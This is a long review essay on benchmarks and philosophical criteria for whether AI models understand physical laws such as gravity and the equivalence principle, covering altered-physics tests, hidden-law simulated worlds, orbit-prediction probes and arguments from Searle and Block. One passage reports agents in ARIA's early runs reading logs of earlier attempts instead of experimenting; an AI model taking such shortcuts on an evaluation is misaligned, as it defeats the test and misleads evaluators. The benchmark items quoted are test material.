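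Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, used collisions that break the laws of mechanics to test models that accept both images and text. In one case, a moving object hits a resting object of equal mass and carries on at the same velocity, when in reality it would lose speed. The models saw example videos before predicting the outcome of a new collision. These examples improved the predictions only when the physics they showed agreed with what the models had already learned. But many of the models relied on the text and made little use of the videos, so difficulty reading the images may explain part of the failure.

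Altered questions can also be flawed because a change in one law affects others. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) asks about a universe where gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. If a planet moves twice as far from its star, the force should drop to an eighth, and a model that answers "a quarter" has used Newton's law instead. But the question starts with a planet in a stable circular orbit, and no circular orbit is stable under an inverse-cube law, because the slightest disturbance can send the planet spiralling inwards or outwards. A model that pointed this out would show a better understanding of the altered law than one that accepted the premise.

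Zhang's own test is more demanding, because the models have to find the altered law themselves. Each model reads ten or twelve everyday observations from an invented world. It writes down rules that explain them, restates the rules so that someone else could use them, and makes predictions for new situations. Every stage takes place in a fresh session, and a list of banned words, such as "force" and "inertia", discourages the model from falling back on textbook physics. Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in three worlds:

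| World | What is different | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A steady push gives a steady speed, and everything falls at one constant speed | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's | Heavier bodies fall faster, and each substance seeks its natural place | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measured quantity shrinks by 1 per cent per second | 0 of 15 |

These tests measure whether a model can stay within a given theory, so a model can fail by applying what it knows of real physics. In the F = mv world, Gemini went back to the real law, F = ma, in four of its five runs. GPT-5.5 had the physics right every time but failed three runs because its list of rules was badly organised. If only the physics counted, 9 of the 15 runs would have passed. In Aristotle's world, one Claude run failed partly because it predicted how a feather would fall in an evacuated chamber instead of rejecting the vacuum as impossible.

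The failures in Decay World are the most relevant to the falling cabin. In 60 numerical predictions, the models always got the direction of the change right, but they got its size wrong in 23, usually because they used a relation from real physics. For example, a weight on a spring that swings 10 centimetres at first should swing about 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. In real physics the energy of the swing is proportional to the square of its width, so a model that let the energy shrink by 1 per cent per second would get 6.1 centimetres. An examiner who asks only whether the wooden ball sinks would miss this kind of mistake, so the examiner should also ask how long it takes.

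### Disguising a discovery

Another approach, unlike altering a law, keeps the historical discovery but hides what it is. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) developed a general method for this in *AInstein*. Their NeurIPS abstract describes turning "landmark discoveries" into conceptual puzzles without the specialist terms and asking models to reconstruct the solutions.

The full paper's main test is more modest, using 1,214 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference rather than famous discoveries. One model reads a paper's abstract and writes a statement of the problem that leaves out the solution. A second model sees only that statement and proposes a method. It revises the proposal until the proposal passes its own review and then another model's, usually after five or six model calls in all. The second model cannot search the web or look anything up.

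Mishra and colleagues report two scores. The success rate is the share of problems for which a judging model finds the proposal both feasible and complete. Rediscovery is the share for which a successful proposal also matches the published method. When the solver was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the success rate was between 70 and 79 per cent, and rediscovery was at most 19 per cent.

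Two models independently rediscovered the idea behind a memory system for data arranged in hierarchies. The published solution used hyperbolic geometry, in which space widens rapidly with distance and so has room for a branching tree. Another problem was how to speed up AI agents that work in sequence. The published solution used a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before it is certain those steps will be needed, but both models proposed ordinary efficiency measures. Mishra and colleagues see a pattern in which the models do well with methods already familiar in a field but miss analogies from elsewhere. That would be a serious limitation in an Einstein test, since Einstein's idea about gravity drew on an analogy with electric fields.

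High success with low rediscovery is weaker evidence of real problem-solving than Mishra and colleagues take it to be, because nobody built or tested any of the proposals. The success rate also depends on the judging model. In one configuration it was 74.1 per cent with one judge and 84.1 per cent with another. Twenty expert researchers compared the models' proposals with the published solutions without knowing which was which. In 73.5 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better. But they often disagreed with one another, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A proposal that differs from the published paper could also have been recalled from another paper.

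The method has a further difficulty with famous discoveries. A disguised version of Einstein's problem might read: "Every substance has two numbers. One measures how hard it is to set moving, and the other measures how strongly a certain influence acts on it. Careful measurements show that the two numbers are equal for every substance, and nobody knows why. In the accepted theory, the influence also acts instantly, which contradicts another well-tested theory. What could explain all this?"

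A model that has read a few accounts of relativity could easily recognise this puzzle, although it doesn't mention gravity, mass or falling. The equality of the two numbers reveals the source, but the examiner can't leave it out because the argument depends on it. A problem from an obscure machine-learning paper is easier to disguise, since few other texts describe it. An examiner could check the disguise by asking the model in a separate session which discovery the puzzle resembles. The disguise has failed if the model names Einstein, but it may have failed even if the model doesn't, because a model may draw on something it has read without being able to name the source.

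The disguise would be more useful combined with an altered fact. If the two numbers in the puzzle were equal for every substance except one, a model that recognised Einstein's problem and gave his answer would be wrong.

### Worlds with hidden laws

A third approach is to put the model in a simulated world whose designers have made up its laws and kept them secret. Memorized answers should then be useless, so the model has to experiment.

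The British research funding agency ARIA built a test of this kind, called Albert, and described it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026). Albert has five worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. The same language model plays several roles in turn, making some first observations, proposing hypotheses, choosing one to test and running the experiment. It repeats this until it submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

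GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest models ARIA had tested at the time, did best. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini found only two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and no model found all five. Scores had risen considerably within six months, and both models have since had successors.

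Two features of the scoring raise these results. Each model had three runs in each world, and only the best one counted. If a model has a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a single run, its chance of doing so at least once in three is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70.

ARIA also did not penalize wrong rules, so a model could submit many guesses and be scored only on the correct ones. But ARIA gave no credit for partly correct rules, which lowers the scores.

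ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from seeing which physics rules the models missed or whether those rules were unusually obscure. Secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. In early runs, some agents with access to the logs of previous attempts read them instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to seal off each run. ARIA also notes a risk that worlds designed with help from language models may suit language models.

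### Finding a law and finding an anomaly

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test limited to physics, and half of its 22 worlds are public. The model places particles in a simulator, watches how they move, then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It passes only if the predictions are accurate and a judging model finds that the explanation meets a standard written by experts. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4 per cent of the worlds in a single attempt and 50 per cent in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately but explained it less well, so a model can fit the data without having found the law.

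Chance affects the results of these tests a great deal, so a single run is weak evidence of what a model can do. In one world, the force between particles reverses direction at regular intervals. In one run there, Claude Opus 4.7 saw the speeds oscillate in its first experiment, watched the particles longer, and found the law. In another, it settled early on a force that depends only on distance and then made its experiments shorter and shorter, so it never saw the reversal.

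*DiscoverPhysics*, like most such tests, tells the model that there is a law to find and that it may differ from ours. Einstein had no such notice in 1907, and neither does the model in LongChang, the test presented in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model is in a virtual room with balls and boxes that it can push, throw and lift, and it can build its own instruments. The prompt tells it only to explore freely and report what it learns. One scene follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law.

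One of these laws resembles the world of wood and iron, except that the rate of fall depends on the amount of matter instead of the kind. A ball with four times the mass falls with half the acceleration, so Galileo's result fails. A model can discover this only if it drops a heavy and a light ball side by side.

The results, from October 2026, are the newest for any of these tests. A model was credited with discovering the altered law only if it identified the full law and supported its report with experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but the judge rejected the evidence in every one of its reports. The judge was GPT-6.1-Sol, which is an OpenAI model like Astra, so it would be worth repeating the scoring with another judge before concluding that only one model can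 discover the law.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra after telling it to look for altered laws and giving it a clue about the scene. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent, so some of the failures came from not noticing or not pursuing an anomaly. In one scene, a hidden force pushes a red ball north but pauses for ten seconds after any push or throw. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start to move by itself and postponed its planned experiment to find out why. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and went on with its plan. Even with the clue, GPT-6 Astra missed more than two thirds of the laws, often because it had found an effect without working out when it applies.

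The scene with ordinary physics provides a check that Albert lacks. Across all the models, the judge rejected 36.1 per cent of reports on this scene because they claimed a law had been altered when none had, or gave an unsupported explanation. One model concluded that a grey tile was slippery because a ball had travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving when the model pushed it.

Models can also fail to recognise their own good ideas. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) asked them for laws that explain data from ongoing research in six disciplines. They had some success but did not consistently choose the best law among the candidates they had produced. Einstein and Grossmann made a similar mistake in 1913.

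### What each method rules out

| Method | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Altered falling problem | Reciting the usual answer about free fall | Routine use of Newton's second law |
| Disguised discovery | Finding the answer from its usual keywords | Recognising the discovery from its structure |
| World with hidden laws | Remembering that world's laws | Trying out types of law already known from physics |

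Hidden worlds give the strongest protection against answers from memory, but they don't rule them out. Several worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* use ideas with a long history, such as an ether or unseen dark matter. One has a force that fades exponentially with distance, which the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa proposed in the 1930s to explain what holds atomic nuclei together. A model that has read about these ideas can try them one after another. NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks described in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), is even closer to known physics, because it modifies familiar laws and the model must find the new equation. Trying known types of law first is a legitimate skill that physicists also use, but it differs from coming up with a new type.

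The altered falling problem gives less protection against memorized answers but tests Einstein's argument more directly. Finding a strange force in a simulator doesn't require thinking about the equivalence principle, whereas the question about the wooden ball depends on the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, the fact from which Einstein started. The question is also easy to vary, so an examiner can change the materials and the ratios, or let the two masses be equal for everything except the air in the cabin, and compare the model's answers across hundreds of versions.

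None of these methods tests Einstein's boldest step, which was to extend the equivalence from mechanics to all of physics. A designer could add a lamp to the falling cabin, but would then have to decide whether light in that world also obeys the equivalence. The claim that the laboratories are fully equivalent would be right if it does and wrong if it doesn't, and the model would have the same evidence either way. The examiner could fairly check only whether the model presented the claim as a conjecture and proposed testing it with the lamp.

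## Does a model that predicts motion correctly hold the law behind it?

A model can predict motion accurately without knowing the law behind it, as GPT-5.5 did in *DiscoverPhysics*. Astronomy has a famous example. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus and speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun. An astronomer can use his rules to work out where Mars will be in ten years, but the rules don't explain what keeps Mars on its ellipse, and they can't be used to predict how an apple falls.

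Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, gives the force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between their centres and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do answers to questions that his rules don't cover. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree, so it should accelerate towards the Earth at

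9.8 ÷ 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared,

which agrees with the size and period of its orbit. The Moon is in free fall too, and misses the Earth only because it also moves sideways. A network that holds Newton's law should be able to make the same kind of transfer, from orbits to something else that depends on the force.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (A foundation model is a network trained once on a lot of data and then adapted to many tasks.) They simulated planets moving around a star and recorded their positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a network with 109 million parameters and the same basic design as a language model on 10 million of these sequences. It learned to predict the next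 position much as a language model predicts the next word. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word.

The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped.

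The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A network could therefore get a perfect score by Kepler's method, without working out a force.

### How the probe works

A few data points never settle how a curve continues. Any learner has to fill the gaps in its own way, and how it does so is evidence of what it took from earlier training. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues measured it as follows:

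1. They invented 100 quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers that fix a planet's motion in Newton's mechanics: its position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses. Together these numbers are the planet's state.
2. For each quantity, they took a fresh copy of the trained network and trained it further on only 100 examples. This further training is called fine-tuning.
3. Each copy then predicted its quantity for orbits outside those examples.
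4. They compared the predictions for many pairs of inputs. If the network had organised orbits by their Newtonian state, inputs with nearly the same state would get nearly the same values, and inputs with different states would usually get different ones.
5. As a standard, they gave the same task to a simple program that received the true state.

The network did badly. It often gave similar values to very different states, and different values to very similar ones.

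Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A program that looked up the two most similar states did well with the same information.

### Five formulas, none of them Newton's

To see what law the network's answers implied, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program tries formulas and keeps the one that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and called each sample a galaxy. In the results, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

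| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. For the program that received the true state, the same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples.

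All five samples came from one network and one pool of test orbits, so the differences between their formulas mainly show that no simple formula fits the network's answers. It goes too far to say, as Vafa and colleagues do, that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, or, as 张 does, that it produced a different law for each planetary system. The second formula is hardly a law at all. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula gives 0.54 for every planet.

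The test also asked for something that these orbits cannot reveal. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, for the same reason that a cannonball and a pebble fall together, so nobody can work out m₁ from a list of positions. The comparison program received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues eased the problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, from which anyone who knew Newton's law could calculate the rest. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, which both move visibly, so that their paths do reveal the masses. The resulting formula was

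F ∝ m₁ e^(−r),

which at least weakens with distance, but is still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they had scaled the forces so that the planet's mass dropped out, and the network failed there as well. The missing mass therefore explains only part of the result.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks may keep only the information they need for the next prediction. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

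### The same task for language models

Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the leading language models of mid-2025, so they put the examples in the prompt. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the Sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them labeled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the outcome at the others. Each model did the task for five solar systems, and most of the results were poor.

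Someone who thinks of Newton can solve it quickly. In the example prompt, the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The square of its distance from the Sun is then 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the outcome should be

0.0212 ÷ 657 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

All three models had read Newton's law many times, but they mostly failed to apply it to a list of numbers without a label.

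The formulas that Vafa and colleagues fitted to these answers are weaker evidence. In the formulas for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the force is proportional to the planet's mass alone. But there were only five planets, whose masses could differ by a factor of up to 10,000, while the distance in the example changes by about 5 per cent. Mass would dominate such a fit even if a model's answers followed the inverse-square law within each orbit.

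The prompt gave the language models all the positions, so they did not have to predict any orbits. A popular account, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, mistakenly credited them with predicting the orbits accurately, and reported that they then made up strange laws of force. All three models have since had successors, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

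### A change of training that brings out the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins starts out as an unrelated symbol, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this map only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate map, a network cannot calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

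Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates as plain numbers. They added random noise to the training positions, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Then they looked for weighted sums of the network's internal activity that matched either the force or the size and shape of the ellipse:

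| Past positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network works like Kepler, and with two, it works like Newton. The reason is that two positions are too few to fit an ellipse. The best method left is to repeat the planet's last step and correct it for the pull of the Sun:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

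Any network that predicts well from two positions must therefore compute the acceleration in some form. The result is less impressive as a discovery because Liu and colleagues supplied much of Newton's mechanics when they kept the network from using earlier positions. Their star also had the same mass in every orbit, whereas in Vafa and colleagues' data the mass varied by a factor of ten. A network can't infer that mass from two positions, so it would need at least three.

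The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better, because using many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction may therefore make a network less likely to learn the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the force only because they knew what to look for, and that the network never produced an equation.

Designers can go further and build the form of the law into the model. The network in *LaWM* (2026) learns the energies and forces in each scene from real video, but its designers supplied the equation that computes motion from them.

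### Does the probe erase what it is looking for?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the probe. Fine-tuning adjusts all of a network's parameters, so the examiner is no longer testing the network that learned the orbits.

Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and trained only a simple readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. They tested it on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. The readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning by the method of Vafa and colleagues. A readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already computed part of what was needed to find the force. The star always had the same mass in the fine-tuning data, and Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning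 on such narrow data had weakened the network's record of speed and distance.

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate what a network had learned before the test. In a simulated supernova, where the original networks predicted poorly, the readout reached a correlation of only about 0.2. A fine-tuned network reached 0.71 because it had learned the quantity during the test.

So the failed force test is weaker evidence than it first seemed, but the readout doesn't prove that the network uses Newton's law. The readout was off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula Internò and colleagues fitted to it had an inverse-square term plus a remainder that also depended on distance and the star's mass. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and the ellipse-fitting network of Liu and colleagues reached about 0.9 on its own, simpler data. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out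 that a readout cannot show whether a network uses the information that can be read from it. A researcher could test whether it does by changing the internal value that matches the force and checking whether the predicted position shifts as Newton's law requires.

Changing the strength of gravity is another way to test a network without fine-tuning it. The network in *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) learned from a narrow range of gravity values, and its long predictions stayed accurate at values outside that range. A network that had only memorised typical falls would probably fail this test, though a good approximation can also stay accurate somewhat beyond its training data.

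### How things fall in generated videos

Video generators produce short films from a written prompt or a first image. They learn from large collections of video in which things often fall, so they might have learned how things fall or only what falling usually looks like.

Human ratings can fail to distinguish motion that obeys a physical law from motion that only looks plausible. For *PhyGround* (2026), people rated 2,000 videos from eight generators. To judge gravity, they were told that unsupported objects fall, projectiles follow curves and poured liquids descend. A ball that falls at a third of the correct acceleration fits this description.

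Video generators do worse when their output is measured. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (September 2026) reported the acceleration of falling objects in generated videos. One generator averaged 3.36 metres per second squared, a little less than the acceleration on Mars. Another, Cosmos-3, averaged 8.09, fairly close to the Earth's 9.8, but with a standard deviation of 11.94. If the values followed a bell curve, about one object in four would accelerate upwards. Two other generators produced no videos in which the researchers could reliably identify both the release and the impact.

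Such measurements depend on the scale of the scene. A ball that seems to fall too slowly from a table might be falling correctly from a much larger table. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) avoids this problem by having two balls fall from different heights in the same video. If *h* is the height and *t* the time of fall, then

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂,

whatever the scale, the frame rate or the strength of gravity. A ball released four times as high must take twice as long, on the Moon as well as on the Earth. The generators made objects fall too slowly and failed this test too, so a misjudged scale cannot be the whole explanation.

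Newer tests rely more on measurement. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) gave eight generators 40 tasks, including free fall and collisions, and found that smooth, consistent videos did not reliably pass explicit physical tests. One task in *PhysQ2QBench* (November 2026) shows three balls falling in the same uniform field, and the judge must support each verdict with a frame from the video.

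Training can make falling objects in generated videos move more realistically. In *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), researchers rewarded a generator for motion that obeyed Newton's laws in simulated scenes, and it then also did better on 361 real videos of falling objects. Here too, the researchers supplied the law. A generator that made every released ball accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared would still be wrong inside a freely falling cabin, where the ball should float.

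### From orbits to language models

A language model can write out the inverse-square law without using it, and an examiner who reads only its explanations will not notice. The examiner can test whether the law affects the model's predictions by asking for numerical predictions at new points, or by measuring how an object falls in a video the model generates. Examining a network's internals can reveal more, because two networks that predict equally well may use different methods.

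But the orbit network differs from a modern language model in training as well as size. It has about a ten-thousandth as many parameters as the largest language models, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. It was also trained only on coordinates, with no text about force. Language models are trained on text that states Newton's law in many forms, and they can often apply the law to problems in words. The orbit network's failure is not evidence against that ability. But success on such problems doesn't show that a language model could find the law from raw positions. Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, still thought in September 2026 that AI models could not infer general laws from sparse data, according to 张.

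In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the networks with people, who he says regularly move from accurate predictions to a world model. People were slow to do this for gravity. Kepler died in 1630 without finding the law, and Newton published it 57 years later. Newton also had Galileo's work on falling bodies, while the orbit network had only the ellipses.

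## What would a model have to show to count as understanding the equivalence principle?

The orbit network predicted planets without Newton's law, and a language model can recite that law without using it. Whether either of them understands gravity depends on what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measured distances in a table. EQUATION calculates them from

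d = ½ g t².

On a test with real objects, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about which system understands more. Someone who thinks understanding consists in performance could rate LOOK-UP higher, while someone who thinks it consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how distance depends on time, would rate EQUATION higher and treat the scores as indirect evidence.

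The two views are closer on new cases. LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that isn't in its table, so someone who judges by performance can also prefer EQUATION. A model that has only stored the sentence "a falling passenger feels weightless" is a LOOK-UP with one entry.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

The philosopher Henk de Regt ties understanding to skill. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline, without exact calculation. They understand a phenomenon if they can use an intelligible theory to give an explanation that fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

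Suppose a physicist hears that a lamp is shining across a laboratory on Earth. She imagines the laboratory accelerating through empty space instead and says at once that the light will hit the far wall slightly low. She doesn't need to know that the drop is 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. She can also say that the lower of two clocks runs slow before she has written down gh/c². A colleague who can derive both results but can't tell which way the ray will bend until he has done the calculation would not meet de Regt's criterion. He might still understand the theory in some other way, since de Regt offers the criterion as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

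A theory doesn't have to be true to give understanding. Otherwise, most past science and all idealised models would give none. So the equivalence principle can give understanding even though Einstein stated it for a uniform gravitational field, which no planet has.

The criterion is too easy for language models, though. It separates people who have an intuitive grasp of a theory from people who can only calculate with it, and a language model tends to have the opposite weakness. Popular books state that light bends and that lower clocks run slow, so a model can produce these consequences from memory. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) adapts the criterion to machines and usefully adds that the machine must also use the consequences in a new context.

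Other philosophers focus on the step from having an explanation to grasping it. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* treats that step as an achievement that needs its own account. A student who copies the elevator argument from the board has an explanation of why light bends, but she may not grasp it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes roughly measuring how much someone has grasped by how wide a range of altered situations they can predict, and how precisely. On this view, prediction alone isn't enough in science, because a person can handle a thing expertly without being able to say how, as a juggler may predict falling balls very well without knowing any physics.

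### What, why and what if

De Regt and three colleagues later proposed a way to test both people and machines (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*). They argue that understanding is an ability, which examiners can observe, and that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Teachers don't inspect a student's brain before marking an exam, and de Regt and his colleagues see no reason to require such an inspection for a machine.

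Their benchmark would contain three kinds of question. Take a spring balance with a block hanging from it, in a cabin that is falling freely:

- A what-question checks for information. What does the balance show? (Zero.)
- A why-question checks for an explanation. Why does it show zero, although the Earth pulls on the block as hard as before? (The balance and the block fall together, so the spring has nothing to hold up.)
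- A what-if question checks whether the explanation can be put to work. What would the balance show if the cabin accelerated downwards at only half of *g*? (Half the usual weight.) What if air resistance slowed the cabin until it fell at a steady speed? (The full weight, although the cabin is still falling.)

Experts in each field would write the questions, keep the answers off the internet and run every test several times. The score would be a weighted count of right answers, so understanding would come in degrees.

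This is a plan, with no results for any model, and the scores would depend heavily on how the questions were weighted. If a test had ten questions of each of the three kinds and all counted equally, a system with a perfect memory for facts and stock explanations could score 67 per cent without answering any what-if questions. Barman and colleagues want to keep the easier questions because they show partial understanding. That is reasonable, but the three scores should then be reported separately.

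Krenn and colleagues had the more ambitious aim of saying when a machine has gained *new* scientific understanding. They distinguish three roles for AI. As a computational microscope, it shows people what no instrument can reach. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, changed how biologists saw the sugars on its surface. As a resource of inspiration, it produces surprises that people then make sense of. For example, a program designed a quantum experiment with far more entanglement than its users expected, and they worked out the general principle behind it. As an agent of understanding, the machine would work out the principle itself. In 2022, after asking dozens of scientists and searching the literature, they found no example of this third role.

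One proposed test of understanding involves a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, which may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student. The referee then questions both separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of the teacher's explanations from that of the student's, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

Barman and colleagues found three faults in this test. A good teacher may fail because the student learns slowly. A teacher can also pass when both are equally wrong, for example if both say that astronauts float because there is no gravity in orbit, since their explanations match. And the result depends on who the referee is and what the referee asks. They propose instead testing the student before and after the lesson, with different questions, and testing the teacher separately.

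A model that can teach the equivalence principle must still be tested separately on whether it understands the principle. Krenn and colleagues also suggest that a machine has understood something if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. But Einstein's *Relativity* has taught people about gravity for more than a century, even though the book itself doesn't understand gravity.

### A room, a rulebook and a very large table

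All these proposals judge a system by what it can do. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that correct behaviour can never prove that a system understands.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he cannot read. He follows an English rulebook that matches the shapes he receives with shapes to hand back. The people outside regard the shapes they send in as questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does only what he does, so running a program is not enough for understanding. If the questions were about a lamp in an accelerating cabin, Searle could hand back a flawless account of why the ray bends without knowing that it was about light.

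The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the systems reply, one of the standard replies to Searle. According to this reply, Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some critics think there would then be two minds in one head. If someone asked Searle in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer wouldn't be his own, so they argue that his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the other mind fails to understand it.

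Supporters of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that one with cameras and arms could connect its words with things. Such a robot could drop a ball and ride in a lift. Searle thought camera signals would only give the man in the room more symbols to shuffle. The other minds reply is that people also have only behaviour to go on when judging whether others understand. An examiner who applied Searle's standard therefore could not pass any physics student.

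I think the last reply is the one that matters for testing, whatever the truth about minds.

Searle's argument applies equally to every program, so it can't help an examiner distinguish a program that predicts every ball will float in a falling cabin from one that works out when a ball will sink. That difference is worth measuring even if Searle is right. He accepted degrees of understanding in himself, saying he understood English fully, French less well and German even less, but he said the computer understood nothing.

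Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against a narrower claim, that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. Suppose a huge team of programmers writes down a sensible reply for every possible turn of an hour's conversation, and a machine looks the replies up. The machine would converse as well as a person, but the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on its internal processing, though that processing needn't resemble ours. He thought that if Martians wrote for our journals and traded with us, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

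The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine, because the table would be too big. *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that a room would understand Chinese if it answered from an internal model of the world instead of a table. This works better against Block than against Searle, who allowed the rulebook to contain any program. One commenter objected that the table need not fit into our universe for the argument to hold. That is correct, because Block's argument requires only that the table be logically possible.

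For a real model, however, size matters a great deal. If a question about a falling cabin contains five numbers of three digits each, it has about

1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵

versions. The largest language models have roughly 10¹² parameters, a thousand times too few to store one answer each. A model that does well on a random sample of these questions must be working the answers out by some rule. Finding out which rule takes further what-if questions, or a look at the network's internals.

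### Right definitions, wrong uses

Unlike Block's machine, real models make mistakes, and those mistakes are evidence of what they have grasped. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand in few and predictable ways. Someone who believes that the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the error.

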